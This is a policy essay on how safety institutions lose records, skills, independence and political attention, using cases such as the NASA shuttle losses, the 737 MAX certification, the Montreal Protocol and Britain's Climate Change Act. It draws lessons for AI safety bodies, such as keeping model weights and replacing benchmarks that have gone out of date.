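A programme can keep its funding and still lose knowledge. Some of that knowledge is unwritten skill, which disappears when experienced staff leave. People also need to remember a nuclear waste repository after the programme has ended, or someone might drill into it by accident. Finland's licence requires the repository's operator, Posiva, to identify and store the essential data so that the state can use them after the tunnels close.

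The Nuclear Energy Agency, a branch of the OECD, ran an international project on this problem from 2011 to 2018. Earlier work often focused on warning people 10,000 years from now. In 1984 the linguist Thomas Sebeok, advising on American repositories, doubted that any single message could be understood for so long. He proposed a relay of messages. Each would need to last only about three generations and would include a request to rewrite it for the next three. He also suggested an "atomic priesthood" that would use rituals and legends to keep people away, which would have required deceiving the people it protected.

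The agency's project gave more attention to the first few centuries, when governments and local communities can still pass on knowledge. It distinguished records (the documents) from the knowledge needed to interpret them and from memory (a society's awareness that the site exists). A country could keep all the documents but no longer understand them or remember that the site exists.

Archivists ordinarily keep records that officials or historians may want, and wait for somebody to ask for them. This fails if a drilling company in 2400 doesn't know there is anything to ask about. The archive may also be too large to use, since a repository programme can produce millions of documents, most of which only specialists can understand.

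The project therefore recommended two smaller collections. The first is a short file in plain language that explains what is buried, where it is and why it is dangerous. Many institutions, including some abroad, would hold copies. The second is a selection of technical records that would let future specialists understand the repository and decide whether to repair it or retrieve the waste.

These were part of a list of 35 methods, which also included land-use restrictions, monitoring, surface markers, museums, time capsules and local traditions. The project's final report (2019) advised each country to combine several of them, because they fail for different reasons. An archive can burn, a law can lapse, and people can misread a monument or steal its stone. The methods should also refer to one another, so that someone who finds a marker can learn where the documents are.

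An example with invented numbers can show why variety matters more than the number of copies. Suppose each of four methods of preserving knowledge has a 40% chance of failing over three centuries. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. If there is also a 10% chance of a war that destroys all four at once, the chance of total loss rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.026, or about 12%. More copies in the same city would hardly reduce that risk, but a copy in another country might.

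Japan's tsunami stones show that a warning's effect depends on whether people heed it. Villagers put up hundreds of them along the coast after past disasters. One in the hamlet of Aneyoshi is inscribed with a warning not to build homes below it. Residents obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped about a hundred metres short of the stone. In other places, people had built on low ground despite the warnings.

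A marker could also attract treasure hunters, and some people have argued for leaving repositories unmarked so that everyone forgets them. The agency's project rejected that approach. Nobody can be sure that every trace of a mine will vanish, and people who have forgotten the waste cannot look after it if something goes wrong.

An AI safety body would need its records for decades, not millennia, and would probably have a successor to pass them to. But the important evidence belongs to companies. A test score from 2026 will mean little in 2056 unless someone has also kept the questions, the testing software and a description of how people used the model at the time. To repeat the test, researchers would need the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour. No archive can replace weights that the company has deleted, so the duty to preserve them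 has to apply before the company retires the model.

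## Why do safety bodies stop working while they still exist?

The American nuclear waste fund has kept growing for more than forty years while paying for almost none of the work Congress created it for. That failure is visible in its accounts, but a safety body's failure is harder to see because its job is to prevent accidents, and in most years there would be no accident even without it.

### What quiet years prove

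Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows that years without a visible accident are weak evidence of whether a safety body works or is needed. Yet defenders of the body take those years as proof that it works, and people who want to cut its budget take them as proof that nobody needs it.

Suppose a working regulator leaves a 1% chance of disaster each year and a useless one leaves 5%. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, with the working regulator and 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, with the useless one. After ten such years, an observer who began with even odds should put the probability that the regulator works at 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60), or about 60%. Raising that probability to 95% would take more than seventy years without a disaster.

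A single disaster changes the estimate much more. If one happens in the eleventh year, the 60% falls to about 23%. That could be unfair to the working regulator, which still has roughly a 10% chance of at least one disaster in a decade.

These numbers are invented, but they show why cuts are tempting. A politician who cuts the working regulator down to the useless one still has an 81% chance of finishing a four-year term without a disaster, and the savings appear in the first budget.

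*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) presents a mathematical model of how politicians judge agencies by their failures. The politician knows how often an average agency fails or defies its instructions, but can learn about a particular agency only from its own failures, which are rare and random. Closing an agency is costly and hard to undo, so the politician waits until its failures have done more damage than an average agency's by a certain margin. The model predicts that the risk of closure starts low, rises as evidence comes in, and then falls. Among US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, the risk peaked about five years after an agency began work.

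The press rarely reports an agency's successes, so an agency usually does best by staying out of the news. This is a bad incentive for a safety body, because its warnings make news. Carpenter and Lewis also expect the peak to come later for agencies whose work is hard to observe. Politicians could therefore take much longer than five years to learn whether a body that watches for slow harms is effective.

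NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in January 1986. After flights resumed in 1988, it completed 87 missions without losing another shuttle, and in 2001 a senior official testified that NASA had cut the risk by more than a factor of five. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that the shuttle budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade, and that NASA had handed some of its safety oversight to contractors.

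The board traced the cuts to the end of the Cold War and overspending on the space station, so the quiet period was not their only cause. The run of 87 successful flights was weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. If every flight had carried that risk, the chance of such a run would still have been about 21%.

In 2000, before the second accident, NASA proposed safety upgrades to keep the shuttles flying until at least 2012. Its leaders supported the upgrades only as long as they could find the money, and few went ahead.

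Counting near misses gives much faster evidence. Suppose serious near misses average one a year under a working regulator and five a year under a useless one. A single year with one near miss would raise the probability that the regulator works from 50% to 92%, as much as 58 quiet years would. However, a useless regulator may also fail to record near misses, which would make its figures look excellent. American aviation partly avoids this problem because NASA, not the aviation regulator, collects confidential safety reports from pilots.

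### When warnings become routine

Reports of near misses help only if the people who receive them still see them as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA's engineers and managers stopped seeing them that way before the Challenger accident. She called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually come to accept as normal what their own standards had ruled out.

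Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to reach them, but after some flights engineers found that it had eroded them. The first time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and kept flying. With that decision as a precedent, engineers took later erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as expected, and they accepted a wider range of damage after each safe return. NASA had once put the joint in its most serious risk category but later downgraded it. A month before Challenger's last launch, NASA closed the problem in its tracking system. Challenger launched on a cold morning, a seal failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

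A presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office, but the safety staff at each space centre still reported to that centre's director. The shuttle programme also still paid for most of the safety staff who were supposed to check it.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the old habits "had returned to NASA" by 2003, including too little concern about unexpected behaviour, a "silent safety program" and pressure to launch on schedule. This time the problem was insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle. The design did not allow for this either, but engineers had come to treat the damage as routine maintenance. When a large piece came off in October 2002, managers classified it as less serious than earlier cases and kept flying.

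Two launches later, foam hit Columbia's wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the evidence they needed. The commission on Challenger had criticised NASA for the same reversal of the burden of proof.

By then NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

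The two investigations are not fully independent evidence for Vaughan's theory. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she wrote most of the Columbia report's chapter comparing the accidents. Hindsight also makes the fatal warnings stand out from the many other faults that engineers saw on every flight. But NASA's own records from before the accidents show the downgrades.

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for costs or schedules. NASA adopted a version of this and flew 22 more missions without losing a shuttle before retiring the fleet in 2011. At the earlier loss rate of 1 in 57 flights, the chance of losing none in 22 was about 68%, so the safe flights are little evidence that the reform worked.

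### Delegating more than a regulator can check

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, has let manufacturers' employees carry out some checks on its behalf for more than fifty years. This makes sense because the employees know their companies' aircraft best and the FAA has limited staff. It also seemed to work, since US airlines had only one passenger death in accidents from 2010 to 2018. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argues that this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

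In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 tasks in certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that pushed its nose down in certain conditions. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing did not tell pilots that it existed. In October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings activated the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

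Some people inside Boeing had seen the danger. In 2016 a Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked what would happen if the software activated repeatedly or received false readings. His colleagues did not investigate thoroughly, and no rule required him to tell the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of employees in this role said they had experienced "undue pressure". Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator, whereas federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four. Boeing did not share that result with the FAA and had no duty to.

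The Department of Transportation OIG, an internal watchdog, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An inspection that only checked whether officials had completed each step would have found little wrong. A regulator can delegate a task safely only if it keeps people who could do the task themselves, and its engineers get less practice as they delegate more.

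After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA took back from Boeing the final safety check on each new MAX. In 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks. The FAA returned the whole job to Boeing in July 2026, after Boeing and the inspectors had reached similar findings (Funk 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

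Alternating weeks was a good way to test a delegate, although Boeing knew about the comparison and had a strong reason to be careful during it. But these checks are meant to find faults in individual aircraft, and the 737 MAX's fault was in its design. The inspector general made 14 recommendations about certification and oversight, and two remain open. One of them is to update the rule on adding new technology to existing models, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to a design from the 1960s.

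### What it takes to prove capture

The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture. People often make this charge after a disaster, but it is hard to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a three-part test. First, the accuser must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong. Second, they must show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's. Third, they must show that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to explain an appreciable part of it. Intent matters because companies can also benefit from a regulator's mistakes, coincidence or a policy that serves the public well.

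Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that the laws a legislature passes can stand in for the public interest. The FAA's main legal duty is safety, so the first part of the test is fairly easy to meet. For the second and third parts, the committee describes managers overruling the FAA's experts at Boeing's request, including on lightning protection for the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aircraft certification staff, 56% said outside influence was affecting safety.

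The evidence about MCAS is different because Boeing kept information from the FAA. This suggests that Boeing expected at least some officials to object if they knew, which is evidence against complete capture. Concealment and capture also need different remedies. A duty to disclose test results helps officials who want to do their job, but it doesn't stop managers from ignoring those results.

Closeness between officials and companies does not by itself prove capture. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while coming to share the railways' views. Scholars have often quoted his letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by one man with a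 stake in the matter.

Officials who move between a regulator and its industry raise a similar suspicion, but they may also bring knowledge that the regulator needs. The staff of Japan's old nuclear regulator, for example, knew too little about the plants.

Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting their test. The board decided which American airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge, and critics said it protected established airlines from competition. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss find the evidence of the airlines' intent and influence weaker than people usually assume. Congress removed most of the board's controls in 1978 and closed it at the end of 1984.

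Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off without the regulation, and weak when the industry's influence makes regulation less useful but it still does more good than harm. They expect weak capture to be much more common. Abolition is a reasonable remedy for strong capture, but closing a weakly captured safety regulator would remove the protection it still provides.

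New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the test for capture "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss accept that it will miss some real cases, because companies seldom write down that they intend to corrupt a regulator. The test is a sensible standard for accusing an agency of capture, but too strict for deciding whether to take precautions. A legislature can require officials to publish their meetings with companies, or to wait before taking jobs with them, without proving that anyone has done wrong.

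### Skills that nobody wrote down

An honest regulator can still lose the ability to do its work. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. The American designers they interviewed described relying on judgement as well as on equations and computer programs. MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that the Soviet Union and Britain each took longer than the United States to build a first bomb, even though both had information from scientists who had worked on the American one. They argued that if designers retired without training successors, a country might have to reinvent much of what it once knew.

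The United States had to do something similar with a secret material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some of its nuclear warheads. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and then stopped. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the country needed more to refurbish old warheads, the responsible agency had few records of the process, and almost all of the staff who knew how to make the material had left.

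The agency built a new plant and tried to follow the old method, but the product came out wrong. Engineers at Los Alamos National Laboratory found that modern cleaning removed an impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the material needed that impurity, so even perfect notes would have left it out. Solving the problem took years and delayed the refurbishment.

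The Fogbank engineers could tell they had failed because they could test their product. A safety body may not get such a clear signal. Before Columbia's last flight, Boeing, a shuttle contractor, moved the work of estimating debris damage from California to Texas, and few of the experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The shuttle programme had predicted that the move would increase risk, but Boeing and NASA did not complete the plan to train replacements.

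When foam hit the shuttle Columbia, the new team used a computer model called Crater to assess the damage. The piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater could handle, and nobody asked the experienced engineers in California for help. The team had the right software and procedures but had not learned when not to trust the model's results.

Relearning how to make Fogbank took a long time, and keeping people in practice is usually cheaper than recovering a lost skill. An agency that seldom faces a serious incident can run realistic exercises, have new staff work beside experienced ones for several years, and sometimes repeat an old analysis from the beginning to find out whether it still can. This will look wasteful in a quiet period, because the agency is paying people to rehearse work that nobody currently needs.

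### Tests that go out of date

An AI safety body's measures can also become useless within months, even if its staff are skilled, independent and careful. Older regulators rarely faced this problem on the same scale.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI model can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, and the leading models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November and that ARC Prize verified the result.

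ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning rather than danger, but a safety test can become uninformative in the same way. A test is informative only while some models pass parts of it that others fail. If every model scores near zero, officials cannot tell which is closest to a dangerous ability, and if every model scores near 100%, they cannot tell how far any of them has gone beyond it. Suppose a law had required extra checks for any model that scored above 50% on ARC-AGI-3. In March it would have covered no leading model, but within months it might have covered nearly all of them, including many that posed no unusual risk.

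The score also depends on how testers run the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with software that testers had adapted for OpenAI's models. A safety institute that used only the standard setup would have underestimated what the model could do with better tools, but adapting the setup for each model would make it harder to compare models.

An agency can estimate how long a test will remain useful. If the hardest tasks in a test take people 16 times as long as the easiest, and the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, models would go from the easiest tasks to the hardest in four doublings, or about 16 months. If the agency needs a year to design and approve a replacement, it has to start within four months of introducing the current test.

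An AI safety body therefore has to budget for test design every year, and the law should let officials replace a test without new legislation. Officials could also set in advance the scores at which a test expires, so that retiring it doesn't require anyone to admit failure. Otherwise an institute could go on publishing accurate scores, on time and within budget, long after they were no longer useful for measuring the risk.

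## What keeps governments attending to harms that build slowly?

A safety body can have skilled staff and up-to-date tests and still achieve little if ministers stop reading its reports. Politicians can deal with only a few problems at a time, and a harm that grows slightly each year is rarely one of them. Some laws try to solve this by making governments return to a problem on fixed dates, whether or not it is in the news.

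### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to many domestic problems goes through five stages. At first only specialists and the people directly affected know about the problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. Their enthusiasm weakens once they learn what a solution would cost, especially if many of them benefit from the problem's cause. Interest declines as people get discouraged or bored and turn to another issue. After that the problem gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that politicians created during the enthusiastic stage usually survive.

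Downs relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea by recording 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or closed an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, during or soon after the height of public concern. In five areas with records from before and after the peak decade, activity was on average 66% higher after it than before.

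This supports Downs's view that a burst of attention has lasting effects. But the comparison doesn't adjust for the growth of the federal government as a whole, and an agency can go through several reorganisations without making progress on the problem.

Later researchers found that policy also changes in bursts. *The Politics of Attention* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2005) argues that governments underreact to most information until pressure builds, then suddenly make a large change. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) studied the United States, Belgium and Denmark, and found that resistance to change increased at later stages of policymaking. For example, a member of parliament can ask about a new problem within days, but changing a budget takes far more pressure.

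Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones (2006), in *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas*, report that modern studies find serious policy change more likely when government attention to an issue rises. They say this refutes political scientists' earlier view that much of this attention was for show. Legislators can therefore use a short period of public alarm to pass a law that makes later governments decide again at set times, so that each decision doesn't depend on new public alarm.

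### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known success of this kind is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for decades in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

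The original treaty was too weak to solve the problem, but it was valuable because it included a procedure for strengthening its terms. It only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and the gases already in the air would last for decades.

The Montreal Protocol requires its member governments to review their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. One panel covers the science of ozone, another the effects of its loss, and a third the available technology and its costs. The technology panel includes engineers from the affected industries, who can report which uses of a chemical already have a practical alternative. Without that information, a government could easily accept that ozone was disappearing and still believe that tighter limits were not feasible.

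Once a chemical is on the treaty's list, governments can bring forward its phase-out by a decision called an adjustment. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, as long as it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new limit normally binds every member six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 governments changed the 50% cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

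Adding a new chemical to the treaty takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments needed one in 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs in many products and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments can therefore tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers faster than they can add a new one.

Poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply, but China and India were unwilling to join without help paying for the change. In 1990 the members created a fund that pays the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. Donors top it up every three years, and it has spent billions of dollars on particular factories and projects, whereas the money set aside in the American nuclear waste fund mostly accumulates.

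### The CFC-11 emissions

The treaty faced an unexpected test in 2018. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues had been tracking CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. They reported in *Nature* that since 2012 its concentration in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast as in the previous decade. The slowdown implied that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

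Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the banned gas. In 2019 another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level.

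The treaty's reporting system had missed the problem because each government supplies its own production figures. Scientists detected it only because they had measured the same gas in the same way for decades, without relying on those figures. Detection still took about six years, and the two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Researchers could not trace the rest of the increase, partly because much of the world has no station close enough.

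### How much did cheap substitutes matter?

Critics who doubt that the treaty is a good model point out that CFCs were unusually easy to give up. A few chemical companies made most of them. The largest, DuPont, had resisted regulation, but the American industry's lobby group accepted international limits in 1986, and DuPont promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. It expected to sell the replacements, and a worldwide treaty would keep foreign rivals from undercutting it with CFCs.

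The legal scholar Cass Sunstein emphasises how much the United States expected to gain from the treaty. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the country, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would exceed the costs by more than a hundred to one. The cuts would have been worth making for the United States even if no other country had joined.

These advantages explain much of why governments signed, but less of how a 50% cut became a complete phase-out, because many uses had no good substitute on the market in 1987. DuPont had reduced its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and expanded it again when controls looked probable. The treaty therefore helped create the cheap substitutes that made it succeed. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join.

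Climate policy is a rough comparison. Governments also receive regular scientific assessments of climate change and review their pledges every five years, but the whole economy depends on fossil fuels, and global emissions kept rising for decades. Scheduled reviews make governments decide repeatedly, but they don't make the right decision less expensive.

Ozone depletion was also a slow harm with a striking image, the satellite pictures of the Antarctic "hole" that appeared around the world. But scientists expect ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only in about 2066, so governments have to keep the controls in place for almost eighty years after signing the Montreal Protocol.

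### Britain's Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 applies some of the same methods in one country, to a problem that costs far more to solve. Two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth wrote the first draft in 2005. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) recounts that the Labour government resisted the idea until David Cameron, then the new Conservative leader, supported it as part of his effort to improve his party's image. Labour ministers did not want theirs to be the only major party opposed. In October 2008, 465 MPs voted for the bill, and only five Conservatives voted against it.

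The Act's target for 2050 was originally an 80% cut in emissions from their 1990 level. In 2019, a Conservative government changed this to net zero, meaning that the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. To reach the target, the government must set carbon budgets, each of which limits total emissions over five years. It sets each budget about twelve years ahead, so that companies can plan and governments don't set targets only for themselves. It must also publish policies that can meet the budgets.

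The Climate Change Committee, an independent body, advises on the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. The government must answer the reports but can reject the advice. Cameron had wanted independent experts to set the targets. Labour left that decision to ministers, which makes the committee weaker but harder to accuse of governing without a mandate.

The UK government's duty to respond to the Climate Change Committee produces a detailed public record. Its response to the committee's 2025 report answers the recommendations one by one and runs to about 270 pages in a large-print edition. MPs also use the committee's reports. In its September 2026 session *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), the Environmental Audit Committee questioned the chief executive of the Climate Change Committee about that committee's latest findings.

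Parliament has not always used its role well. According to Smeeton, in *Analysis*, the House of Commons never held a full debate on the sixth carbon budget. Dunne (2024), in *How should Parliament handle the Seventh Carbon Budget*, wrote that Parliament's role in approving these budgets had been widely criticised, including by the prime minister. A vote that almost nobody notices can keep a policy going, but it does little to build support for the costs that follow.

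### What the courts and the progress reports show

The courts have enforced the duty to explain. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for the sixth carbon budget, which covers 2033 to 2037, was unlawful because it did not give enough detail on how the country would meet the target. Ministers published a new plan in 2023, but in May 2024 the court ruled against it too because the minister had wrongly assumed that every policy would work in full.

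These rulings show that a legal target has some force even against a government with a majority in Parliament. Judges can reject an unsound plan, but they do not choose the policies. The Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) notes that the replacement plan, which a Labour government published in October 2025, projects slower emissions cuts from road transport and buildings than the earlier plan did.

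The same report found that emissions in 2025 were 50% below their 1990 level. Britain had met its first three carbon budgets, which covered 2008 to 2022, and was well on track to meet the fourth. This is weaker evidence that the Act worked than it seems, because almost half the fall since 2008 came from electricity supply, where renewable power became much cheaper and European carbon pricing discouraged coal. Parliament had also set these budgets before it adopted the net-zero target, so they were relatively easy to meet.

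The outlook for later targets is worse. Under the Paris climate agreement, Britain has pledged to cut emissions by at least 68% from their 1990 level by 2030. The Climate Change Committee judged that the government had credible plans for 44% of the cuts still needed. Plans for another 15% carried some risk, plans for 19% carried significant risk, and plans for 4% were insufficient. The government had no plans for the other 17%. To meet the pledge, Britain would have to almost double the pace of its cuts.

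An AI safety body could learn from this way of reporting. The committee grades the country's policies years before the 2030 target falls due, while ministers can still change them. It uses roughly the same method each year so that readers can see whether the plans have improved. They had improved slightly since 2025.

### The end of the consensus

On 2 October 2025 the Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act if they won the next election. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argues that the law forces ministers to adopt policies that make people poorer, and proposes replacing it with a strategy for cheap energy. Claire Coutinho spoke against the Act at the party's conference. Eighteen months earlier, as energy secretary, she had written of her government's "unwavering commitment" to the Act's targets. Reform UK, which was then leading in the polls,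 also wanted to abandon net zero.

The Conservatives are right that the Act restricts what a government can do, as its founders intended. Carbon Brief correctly replies that the Act does not prescribe particular policies, but a government that rejected every costly measure could not produce a plan that met the targets, and judges have already rejected two inadequate plans.

Some businesses value that restriction. The head of the CBI (2025), Britain's main business lobby, called the Act "the bedrock for investment" and described repeal as a backwards step. Former prime minister Theresa May, a Conservative, also objected to repeal. Credible commitments can create this kind of business support, because companies that have invested because of a promise lose money if a later government breaks it.

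In September 2026, the House of Commons Energy Security and Net Zero Committee concluded in *Zero sum game* (2026) that the political consensus on climate change had broken down. It blamed a sharp rise in gas prices and pressure on living costs, which it said people wrongly attributed to the move to clean energy. Paul's *Cop out?* (2026) also reports that living costs have displaced environmental issues in voters' minds. This resembles the stage in Downs's cycle when people start to notice costs, although it came almost two decades after the Act.

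The Act still made Parliament decide in the middle of this dispute. On 24 June 2026 the Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The budget requires emissions between 2038 and 2042 to be about 87% below their 1990 level, as the committee had advised. *A decisive moment* (Holder, 2026) reports that Labour, the Liberal Democrats and the Greens supported it, while the Conservatives and Reform opposed it. The day before the Commons vote, the House of Lords had approved a motion regretting the budget by 61 votes to 60 (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), but the motion did not stop it.

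Voting for a 2040 target is easier than voting for a measure that costs people money now. By November the same government was reviewing Britain's rule that carmakers must sell a rising share of electric vehicles. The Climate Change Committee warned in *Dual risk to climate targets and cost of living* (2026) that Britain would probably miss its legal targets if ministers weakened the rule, because electric vehicles account for the largest share of planned emissions cuts up to 2037. If Britain had only distant targets, few people would have connected a decision about car sales in 2026 with emissions in 2035.

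The Climate Change Act remains in force in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in August that his commitment to tackling climate change "completely stands" (Wingate, *Burnham affirms climate commitments*, 2026). The next election is due by August 2029, and the Conservatives would need a majority to carry out their promise to repeal the Act (Ward, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*, 2025). In Britain, a majority would probably be enough. The Act has kept climate change before Parliament for eighteen years, but this has not protected it from a party that campaigns against it.

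### Bodies that speak for future generations

The Climate Change Committee deals with one harm, but a few countries have created an official to defend the interests of people too young to vote or not yet born, whatever the subject. The table compares the best-known examples.

| Body | Main powers | Main allies | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001–06 | Demand information, comment on bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion | A party leader and members of his party | Parliament appointed no successor |
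| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008–11 | Investigate complaints, comment on bills, and ask authorities or courts to stop serious environmental harm | Environmental campaigners | A new constitution reduced the office to a deputy's post |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, since 2016 | Review public bodies and make recommendations that they must answer | The Labour government that created the post | Still operating after ten years |

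Israel's commission worked inside the Knesset, the country's parliament. Its only commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could give an opinion on almost any bill outside defence and foreign affairs. He had no veto, but a committee had to give him reasonable time to prepare his opinion. Near a budget deadline, a request for more time could be almost as powerful as a veto. Some members resented this interference and the cost of the office.

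The commission's main supporter was Yosef Lapid, who led the secular party Shinui. Shinui lost all its seats in the 2006 election, the year Shoham's term ended. The Knesset did not replace Shoham and later repealed the law that created the commission.

Hungary's ombudsman for future generations grew out of years of campaigning by the environmental group Protect the Future. Parliament elected the lawyer Sándor Fülöp to the post in 2008, and his office investigated hundreds of complaints from the public. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two-thirds of the seats, enough to write a new constitution. In January 2012 a single ombudsman took over Fülöp's work, with a deputy responsible for future generations. The deputy can give advice but has much less power to act alone than Fülöp had.

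Wales chose a weaker design. Its 2015 law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do, and a commissioner checks whether they have. A body that receives a formal recommendation from the commissioner must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way to reach the same result. It must publish its response. The commissioner cannot fine anyone or stop a project. In an early case about a school closure, a judge considered the law's duties too general for an individual to enforce in court.

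The first Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, criticised a plan for a new motorway near Newport. The first minister cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. Howe's criticism may have influenced him, but he had other strong reasons to cancel the plan, and nobody can tell whether he would have done so anyway.

### Do stronger powers shorten a body's life?

These histories suggest that a body with the power to obstruct politicians will not last long. The two that could delay or obstruct decisions lasted about five years and less than four, while the one that can only demand an answer has lasted more than ten. This is plausible, because politicians have more reason to close an office that gets in their way.

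Three cases can't establish that weaker powers help a body last. If powers made no difference and each body was equally likely to last longest, the weakest would still do so a third of the time. Political differences could also explain the result. Israel's commission lost its main ally in an election, and Hungary's ombudsman faced a new governing party with enough votes to change the constitution, but Labour led the Welsh government throughout the commissioner's first ten years. Lewis found that American agencies were more likely to close under a president from another party, so Wales's commissioner might have lasted longest even with stronger powers.

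The Hungarian case fits the theory worst. The new constitution reorganised all four of the country's parliamentary ombudsmen, including the one for data protection. The EU's highest court later ruled that his early removal was illegal. Fidesz was concentrating power generally, so a weaker environmental ombudsman would probably have lost the office too.

There is also evidence against a general rule that the power to obstruct shortens a body's life. Regulators can block companies' plans and fine them, yet in Lewis's data they survived longer than other agencies. Perhaps the power to obstruct shortens a body's life only when it can be used against the legislators who decide whether the body continues. Finland's Committee for the Future, which has existed since 1993, would fit this narrower explanation. Its members are MPs, and it advises the rest of parliament but cannot block anything. However,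 it is only one more case, from a country with unusually stable politics.

Even if the theory is right, a weak body is not necessarily the better choice, since an office can survive by causing nobody any trouble. To tell whether the Welsh commissioner is useful, an auditor would have to compare public bodies' decisions before and after the commissioner's recommendations, and check whether the reasons they gave for rejecting any were sound.

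### The democratic objection

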